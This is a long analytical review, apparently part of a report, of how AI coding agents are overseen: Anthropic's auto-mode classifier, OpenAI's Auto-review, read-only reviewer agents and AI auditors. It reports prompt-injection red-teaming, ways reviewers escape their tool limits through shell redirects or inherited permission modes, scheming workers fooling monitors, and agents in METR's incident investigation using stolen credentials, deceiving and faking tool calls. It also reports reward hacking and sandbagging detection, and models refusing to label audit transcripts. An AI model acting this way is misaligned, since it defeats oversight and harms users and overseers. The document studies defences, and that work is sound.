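Anthropic hid the worker's own text from the classifier so that the worker couldn't persuade it to approve something dangerous, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed or that the worker had created the files it was trying to delete. Anthropic also hid the tool results because they could contain a prompt injection.

Anthropic also tried giving the classifier the worker's messages and the tool results, but the classifier then did worse on the set of overeager actions. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript works better because it is easier to read and contains less of the worker's own account of events. It added both kinds of text together and published no figures for this comparison, so it's unclear how much worse the classifier did or which kind of text was responsible.

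When Anthropic also hid the user's messages and left only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions. But it blocked actions that users had plainly requested, because its input didn't include those requests.

Verifiers of finished work did better with fuller access, but auto mode mainly has to decide whether the user agreed to an action, and the worker's explanation is poor evidence of that. The classifier also can't see tool results, so if a worker wants to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the worker found it in a list or invented it. Anthropic accepts this limitation because hiding tool results protects against prompt injection.

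Anthropic later restored some of the classifier's context in a different form. In a two-week trial, Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic examples of attacks that had succeeded, recommended ways to stop them, and kept a separate set hidden. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, mainly whether a code repository was public or private, what state the project's files were in, and which kinds of data could go where.

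On the hidden set, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The improvement on the hidden set is good evidence that Anthropic hadn't just patched the examples it received. But Anthropic didn't publish the effect on false alarms, so the classifier may have improved partly by blocking more actions of every kind. The new data rules and the new facts were also introduced together, so it is impossible to say how much the facts contributed.

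The program collects most of these facts itself. For example, it can show the classifier the project's current status before a command that would discard unsaved changes. The status shows what the command would destroy, so the classifier does not need to read the worker's explanation. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the general trade-off, in which a monitor needs enough context to decide, but more text increases cost, delay and the risk of prompt injection.

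### Comparison with people

To compare auto mode with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm. Auto mode judged the same commands.

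| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), while auto mode caught 937 (89 per cent). Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone, so inattentive approval adds very little to an automated check.

The testers may have been less careful than people working on their own projects, since they had nothing to lose, but knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful. Neither effect seems likely to explain a gap this large. But the published results don't include false alarms for either side, and the commands were obviously dangerous. People may do relatively better when a decision depends on something only they know, such as whether a colleague still needs a file.

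The study also provides direct evidence of approval fatigue. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. Fatigue may not explain all of the testers' decline, because those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the start.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May to June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model rated how harmful each session's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions.

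Users chose their own mode, so this wasn't a randomised test. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anyone who follows that advice will use manual approval for the work most likely to cause serious harm, which will make manual approval look worse. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If those systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode than in manual mode, the share with serious harm would be lower in auto mode even if the overseer had prevented nothing. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but is much weaker evidence.

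### Ambiguous permission

The independent tests gave far worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 on 128 requests for four routine jobs: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The requests varied in how precisely they described the task, how many items they could cover, and whether they concerned a test system or a live one. For example, a user might ask the worker to clean up "my stale job for ticket 4812" when other people had similar jobs. An answer key listed which items the worker was allowed to change.

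The workers attempted 253 changes. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 that affected something outside the permitted list, a miss rate of 81.0 per cent. It also blocked 22 of the 111 permitted changes, or 19.8 per cent.

Part of the problem was that auto mode doesn't review edits to project files, which made up 93 of the changes. Of the 160 changes the classifier did review, it missed 70.3 per cent of the forbidden ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the permitted ones. Auto mode raised the share of tasks that workers completed safely from 29.7 to only 32.8 per cent.

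Ji and colleagues stress that their 81 per cent isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17 per cent. They built the tasks so that permitted and forbidden items were close neighbours, while Anthropic collected mistakes from ordinary work. A model also labelled which changes were forbidden, although a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) repeated the 128 tasks with newer versions of both products. Claude Code's overseer, running on Claude Sonnet 5, approved 13 of 24 forbidden actions (54 per cent) and blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones (37 per cent). Auto-review, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, approved 78 of 84 forbidden actions (93 per cent) and blocked 12 of 116 permitted ones (10 per cent). Neither blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted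 ones, so there was no clear evidence that either could tell them apart on these tasks.

The two overseers can't be ranked precisely from these figures, because each judged the actions of its own product's worker and the results vary between runs. When Yang and colleagues had Claude Code's overseer judge the same 24 forbidden actions again, it missed 10 in one run and 16 in another. The outcome for the user was still worse with Codex, where 54 of the 128 tasks ended with a forbidden change, compared with 13 for Claude Code.

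Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 forbidden actions in their study, which also included a third product, Qwen Code, broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in earlier tool results. In one task, the user asked the worker to delete old files for a range of tickets but didn't say whose files. The answer key allowed the worker to delete only the user's own.

Whether approving such actions is a mistake is debatable. An overseer can't enforce a rule it has never received, but it can notice that the request leaves the matter open and refuse approval until the user decides. Anthropic instructs its classifier to do this and to treat whatever the worker chooses for itself as unauthorised. By Anthropic's standard, at least some of these approvals were failures.

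Yang and colleagues next added a sentence to each request that stated the limits, such as whose files the worker could delete, and had the overseers judge the same recorded actions again:

| Overseer | Forbidden actions approved, original → limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original → limits stated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex Auto-review | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |

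Wrong approvals and wrong blocks both fell, which is unusual because making an overseer stricter normally reduces wrong approvals but increases wrong blocks. The added sentences were complete and correct because they came from the answer key, so rules that users write themselves would probably help less.

Better models did not make up for a lack of clear limits. When Yang and colleagues ran Auto-review on the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, it missed 82 of the 84 forbidden actions, while the default model missed 77 in the same test. Replacing Claude Code's model with Claude Opus 5.5 reduced misses from 10 to 1 of 24, but Opus refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. With Opus, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

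### When more context helps

The same study helps explain why extra context has helped some overseers but not others. Yang and colleagues had nine models, in ten configurations, judge the same recorded actions, and varied the evidence and the clarity of the request. The table gives the average miss rates.

| What the overseer received | Original request | Request with limits stated |
|---|---|---|
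| User's request and tool calls | 58% | 9% |
| The same, plus tool results | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus current facts about each item | 59% | 1% |

Without stated limits, extra evidence reduced the average false alarm rate from 25 to 16 per cent but didn't reduce the average miss rate. Knowing that a file belongs to Alice doesn't help an overseer catch a wrongful deletion if it doesn't know whether the worker may delete Alice's files. The effect on misses differed greatly between models. Extra evidence lowered Claude Sonnet 5's miss rate from 80 to 56 per cent but raised GPT-5.6 Luna's from 36 to 53 per cent.

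Tool results became valuable once the request stated the limits, especially for judging job cancellations. The command to cancel a job contains only its number, and the owner's name appears in an earlier tool result. With the limits stated, the overseers missed 60 per cent of forbidden cancellations when tool results were hidden and 4 per cent when they were shown. Anthropic's decision to hide tool results therefore does the most harm when the user has given clear rules but the command doesn't show whether it breaks them. An orchestrator could reduce that harm by looking up the owner and passing only that fact to the overseer, much as Claude Code now supplies the project's status.

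Auto-review made another kind of error. It rates how well the user authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run with the limits stated, it correctly gave 76 of the 84 forbidden actions a low authorisation rating. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because it judged the effects to be small or reversible. OpenAI intended Auto-review to stop serious or irreversible harm, so some of these approvals may reflect its policy more than poor judgement. However, a user who has written "delete only my files" probably expects a firmer limit.

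Stating the limits clearly helped the workers even more than the overseers. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the limits stated, no worker attempted a forbidden action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25 to 94 per cent for Claude Code and from 34 to 99 per cent for Codex. A precise request may therefore prevent more harm from ordinary mistakes than a better overseer would, but it does not protect against a worker that an attacker has taken over.

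### Attackers and scheming models

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products against prompt injection in July 2026. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. In Codex, 5.8 per cent of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review and 19.0 per cent with full access.

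These results mostly measure the workers rather than the overseers. With permission checks disabled, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks left to prevent. An overseer had more room to help in the Codex tests, but full access also removes the sandbox, which may account for some of the difference. The testers used their own browser connection instead of either company's, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

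Trębacz and colleagues state that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security. People and automated attackers at OpenAI found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and the company was working on fixes. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that it shouldn't be "understood as a mechanism for protecting against model scheming", in which a model strategically hides what it intends to do. A scheming worker could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions.

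Anthropic designed auto mode mainly for overeager workers and honest mistakes, since it had examples of those. Anthropic argues that the classifier could still stop a worker with hidden goals if an action broke one of the classifier's rules, because the worker's motives don't affect the verdict. That protection covers only visibly dangerous actions. Both companies therefore recommend also monitoring the worker's reasoning, which might reveal a harmful plan before any single action looks wrong. Neither overseer can do this, because both companies withhold the worker's hidden reasoning from them.

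## Reports from people who run agent teams

Several developers have published accounts of the agent teams they use every day. Their designs are similar in that one agent builds, another reads the result and reports faults, and a person steps in if the two can't finish. These accounts show how people use a design and how it can fail, but not how often it does. They rarely show what caused an improvement, because developers tend to change several things at once. Developers whose reviewing agents proved useless also have less reason to write about them.

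### Build, review, repair

Proxify recommends this cycle in its online guide to building software with agents:

1. A worker with full access to the tools makes a change.
2. A read-only reviewer checks the change against the requirements.
3. If the reviewer finds faults, it writes a repair task for a new worker.
4. The reviewer checks the repaired version, and the cycle repeats up to three times.
5. If faults remain, a person takes over.

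According to Proxify, a reviewer that can edit will silently repair faults instead of reporting them. In the payment example, such a reviewer could restore the weakened test, correct the discount calculation and report that the work passes. The code would work, but nobody would learn that a worker had weakened a test to make it pass. A reviewer without editing tools has to describe the fault before anyone can repair it, and Proxify says this leads to better repairs.

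Both claims rest on experience, and Proxify offers no data for them. Silent repairs also leave some trace in most software projects, because version control records every committed change. That record shows which lines changed, but not that the earlier version was wrong or why. If the reviewer edits the code before anyone commits the worker's version, the record won't include the faulty lines either.

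Another reason, which Phoenix gives in *Tool Access Control*, is that a reviewer often doesn't know why the code looks the way it does, so its repairs can break things the author understood. In his example, a reviewer misreads a safe database query and rewrites it in a form open to SQL injection. He also imagines two reviewers that each find five faults. One repairs three and adds two new bugs, for a net gain of one. The other reports all five, and the author repairs them all.

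Those numbers are illustrations based on the assumption that authors correctly repair every fault they hear about. The measured results are more favorable to reviewers that edit. When Xiang and colleagues let Claude rewrite Codex's programs, it repaired 26 and broke 5.

Phoenix sends repairs back to the original author, who knows the reasons behind the code, while Proxify gives them to a new worker. Vaid's experiments support using a new worker if the first one cheated, since agents that continued in the same conversation were more likely to cheat again. For an honest mistake in complicated code, the author's knowledge probably matters more.

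Bryson's *The Fourth Rule of The Foundry* (2026) describes a team of ten Claude Code agents that also allows at most three rounds of repair per task. The number three seems to be a convention, but a team needs some limit. Each extra round gives a faulty change another chance to pass review, and a worker and reviewer that understand the requirements differently could argue indefinitely at the owner's expense.

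Bryson's reviewer can run builds and tests but never repairs anything. It once caught a cleanup script that had damaged 147 line breaks. Bryson thinks a reviewer that can't run things "can only squint". Phoenix gives his reviewer no way to run commands, because an agent with a command shell can usually write files too.

### Read-only reviewers that can write

Proxify says its reviewer can't write or edit code, but gives it Bash, the tool Claude Code uses to run shell commands, which can change files. Anthropic makes the same mistake in its current documentation, where it describes an example agent with Bash as unable to write files. In Phoenix's example, an agent that may write in only one folder gets around the limit just by using the shell's redirect symbol to put text into a file in another folder.

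Claude Code partly closes this gap. According to Anthropic, it applies the same rules to a command that redirects output into a file as it does to an ordinary edit. But a test script can write files without a redirect. Rules in the settings cover the whole session, so a rule against editing would also stop a worker in that session.

Phoenix proposes a list of approved commands for agents that need a shell. However, his sample code accepts any command that starts with an approved phrase. One approved phrase is "npm test", which runs a project's tests, so a command that runs the tests and then overwrites a file would pass. Claude Code avoids this mistake by splitting a compound command and checking each part.

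Claude Code has a setting that creates the kind of disposable copy described earlier, for a reviewer that needs to run tests. The designer has to make sure the copy includes the worker's latest changes, and still needs a sandbox to firmly limit what the reviewer can do.

Some designers rely on the reviewer's permission mode, which determines which actions need approval. This is a weak limit, because the parent session that starts the reviewer can override it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code ignores the reviewer's own mode when the parent is in one of these three:

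- bypassPermissions, which skips permission prompts
- acceptEdits, which approves file edits without asking
- auto, in which the classifier reviews actions

The reviewer then runs in the parent agent's permission mode. Anthropic warns developers that a subagent may be less constrained than the main agent, and that inheriting bypassPermissions gives the subagent full access to the system without any approval prompts.

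Soldani (2026) notes in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* that interactive sessions now start in auto mode unless the user or their organisation changes the default, so the override usually applies. Auto mode's classifier does not replace the lost limit, because it normally doesn't review edits to project files.

The parent's mode changes only which actions need approval, so it can't add a tool the reviewer lacks. Soldani therefore recommends listing the tools the reviewer may use and limiting the list to tools for reading and searching. He also leaves out the tool for starting subagents, because the reviewer could otherwise hand the work to an agent with more powers.

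Anthropic and Soldani describe several other ways in which a designer can lose a limit without noticing:

| What the designer does | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| Misspells the name of the setting that forbids certain tools | Ignores the setting without an error, so the reviewer keeps the tools |
| Turns on memory so that the reviewer can keep notes between sessions | Enables the tools for writing and editing files |
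| Lets the reviewer start subagents, but only of certain types | Ignores the list of types |
| Distributes the reviewer in a plugin, a package that other users can install | Ignores the reviewer's permission mode and its own checking scripts |
| Makes a formatting error in the settings of a plugin's reviewer | Loads the reviewer without its tool restrictions |
| Adds a script to block commands that write, but the script is missing or crashes | Usually runs the command anyway, unless the designer has told it to block |

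In all six cases the program keeps running with a weaker limit, which is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. The documentation shows that these failures can happen, but not how many reviewers in use have one. A designer can check for them by telling the reviewer to write to a disposable project, as Xu and Chen did with their critics. The check is worth repeating after updates because, according to Soldani, the product's interfaces and limits change weekly.

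The reviewer may also never run. If a user asks for it by name in an ordinary sentence, Claude decides whether to call it. Soldani warns that Claude may instead give the check to a fork, which is a copy of the conversation that produced the work. A fork also has all of that conversation's tools, so the check is neither independent nor restricted. Typing @ before the reviewer's name guarantees that the reviewer runs.

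### Orchestrators that do not build

Some developers also keep the orchestrator from doing the work it hands out. Phoenix's orchestrator can read and search files and start other agents, but it has no tools for writing or for running commands. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, Groth (2026) applies the same principle through a written rule. Each project's agents load a skill, a set of instructions he wrote, and its first rule is that the orchestrator "doesn't build".

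Oskar Groth is the only person at Cindori, which makes Mac apps. When he ran several agents at once, he used to carry information between them himself, for example by copying a bug report from the customer support agent to a coding agent. He also had to remember which agent was working on which part of the code. From late August 2026, an orchestrator did both for him.

Each product or area of the business now has its own orchestrator. It takes Groth's ideas, assigns each goal to a separate agent, follows up, and brings him the questions that need a decision. Each agent works in its own copy of the code, so several can change the same project at once. A fresh agent reviews each change before it goes into the main version.

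Another orchestrator oversees these but does none of their work. It sends new tasks to the right area, keeps a list of unfinished tasks, follows up on anything that has stalled, and gives Groth a summary each morning.

Groth was mainly concerned about his own attention, and he wanted one agent he could talk to about everything in a project. Separation of duty is another reason for the rule, as is the risk that an orchestrator busy making a repair itself will neglect the other agents.

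Groth's agents made 5,001 commits (saved changes) across the company's projects in two weeks. Backdrop, one of the apps, received 2,028 of them, more than it had received in the previous five years.

These figures are weak evidence about the effect of the rule itself. Groth introduced the orchestrator while using Codex, and over the next three weeks Backdrop received between 65 and 92 commits a week, up from ten or fewer during the summer. But it had received 144 in one week in March, when Groth was still directing each agent himself. The jump to 1,516 in a week came after he moved the same set-up to Claude Code and Claude Opus 5.5, and he credits the new model for it. Commits are also a poor measure of output, because Groth had often worked for a day or more before making one.

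The pace makes the reviewing agents more important. In Sensei, another of the apps, 662 proposed changes were merged in five days, or about 132 a day. Even in a ten-hour day, Groth would have had less than five minutes for each, so the fresh reviewers presumably did most of the detailed checking. The counts don't show how many faulty changes the reviewers let through.

### An investigator that skipped files

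Bryson says five of the agents in his team, the Foundry, cannot edit anything. One of them, the investigator, reads a project before the others plan any changes. That means it isn't strictly an overseer, but an overseer that reads finished work can fail in the same way.

The investigator wrote tidy, confident reports that didn't mention the files it hadn't opened. Bryson noticed gaps while checking the team's work, so he built a test project with 191 files and planted 48 facts for the investigator to find, along with some decoys. It found 35, 35 and 48 facts in three runs, so it missed about a quarter of them in two of the runs. It never made anything up. Bryson concluded from the perfect run that the agent could find everything but sometimes skimmed.

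The new version works differently:

1. The investigator gives every file to a separate agent, the file-reader, and runs ten of these at a time. It splits files of more than about 1,000 lines into overlapping sections.
2. Each file-reader reports what its file contains, with line numbers. Its only tool is one for reading files, so it can't edit anything or start other agents.
3. The investigator compares the reports with its own list of files and sends another reader wherever there is a gap.
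4. The final report lists every file that nobody read.

If a project has more than 500 files, the investigator asks Bryson before it starts.

The new version found all 48 facts in each of three runs, while the old version had found 39.3 on average. The cost rose from $0.47 to about $2.31 a run, or about 21 cents for each additional fact. Bryson runs the file-readers on Claude Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest model, and the investigator on the mid-priced Sonnet. Using Sonnet for everything cost $5.57 a run. Using Haiku for everything was cheaper, but it was slower and one run lost its whole report.

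Three runs of each version on one project are too few to give a reliable rate. If the old version had a one-in-three chance of a perfect run, it would have produced three in a row about 4 per cent of the time, so the improvement is probably real. Bryson changed several things at once, but the smaller reading jobs and the search for gaps seem the most likely causes. Limiting the file-reader to one tool keeps it from doing damage or straying from its task, but there is no evidence that this helped it find more facts.

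The list of unread files is useful even if the investigator still skims, because it shows readers of the report where the gaps are. An ordinary program could compile this list more reliably by comparing the project's files with the record of files the agents opened. Neither method would reveal whether an agent misunderstood a file it opened.

### Auditing records after an incident

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had far more records to read when it investigated a July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another research organisation, studied the records during six days at OpenAI.

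They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of words or word fragments, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. This was more than three people could read in the time available, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed large groups of other agents. The investigation used roughly $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

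METR found several kinds of error in the agents' work. One agent left out a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A list of unread records might have exposed the first error, which resembles the one in Bryson's team, but it would not have exposed the second.

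The auditing agents also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one transcript, an agent used stolen login details to submit a malicious change with a harmless-looking description. The auditing agent that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second auditing agent to review the episode, and it suggested that the first might have overstated how serious the behaviour was, since other agents had approved the change.

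This is a real-world example of the problem that Anthropic tried to avoid by hiding the worker's text from auto mode's classifier. METR's auditors couldn't do the same, because they had to read the agents' reasoning to explain it.

The auditors also weren't fully independent of the agents they audited. About 5 per cent of the agents in the incident ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as the auditors, and had knowingly joined in forbidden activity. METR saw no specific case of an auditor lying but wasn't confident that it would have noticed one. It also worried that reading so many transcripts of agents working together against the rules could make the auditors more inclined to do the same. Denying the auditors write access wouldn't have helped with either problem, since they could still mislead the investigators through their reports.

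The auditors' work was hard to check because a short extract from a transcript often made no sense without the surrounding events. Their reports were long and often failed to highlight the most important findings. METR therefore had to trust the auditors substantially. It improved the results somewhat by changing the instructions, but still believed that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

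The records were another weak point. METR estimates that more than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents deliberately faked. All the fakes it found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it might have missed cases where an agent successfully erased the evidence. To see whether transcripts were missing, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the messages. This kind of check is valuable because it compares two sets of records and doesn't rely on an auditor's summary.

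A Semafor column treated the investigation as a test of whether people can use AI to counter dangerous AI, and concluded that the idea "came up short". That seems too harsh, because METR also says that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. The case shows that AI auditors can make such work possible and still introduce errors that people miss. It can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows the correct answer for most of what the auditors reported.

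### Testing AI auditors on labelled records

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) asked five models to find two kinds of misbehaviour, reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), in transcripts of AI agents attempting test tasks. The transcripts came from METR's MALT collection, and people had already labelled them, so Hall and Thompson used the labels to measure error rates.

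The strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80 per cent of the sandbagging at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. In one case, an agent changed the function that scored its work to always return a passing grade. The agent had described the plan in its reasoning, and every auditor caught it.

The sandbagging cases were less natural, because researchers had typically told a model to sabotage its task and then removed any mention of those instructions from its reasoning. The auditors also only had to decide whether a transcript contained a known kind of misbehaviour, which is much easier than METR's job of reconstructing what hundreds of agents had done and why.

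Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect different instructions would have led them to comply, but kept METR's wording so the results would be comparable. Anyone who relies on an AI auditor therefore needs to decide in advance how to handle refusals, and should not count them as clean results.

Catching more misbehaviour also produced more false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging, and an auditor catches 80 of them but also flags 5 per cent of the innocent transcripts. That adds 495 false alarms, so only about one flag in seven is correct. Somebody has to check all 575 flagged transcripts, and 20 cases still go unnoticed. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested aren't suitable where people must catch nearly every case.

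They consider the same auditors extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. Someone who knows an auditor's error rates can correct for them:

estimated share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

In the example, the auditor flags 5.75 per cent of the transcripts, and the formula gives (5.75 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 1 per cent, which is correct.

When misbehaviour is rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can greatly distort the estimate. If the rate on the new transcripts is really 6 per cent, the auditor flags 6.74 per cent of them. Someone who still assumes a 5 per cent rate will then estimate that 2.3 per cent contain sandbagging, more than twice the true share. If 20 per cent of the transcripts contained sandbagging, the same mistake would raise the estimate only to about 21 per cent.
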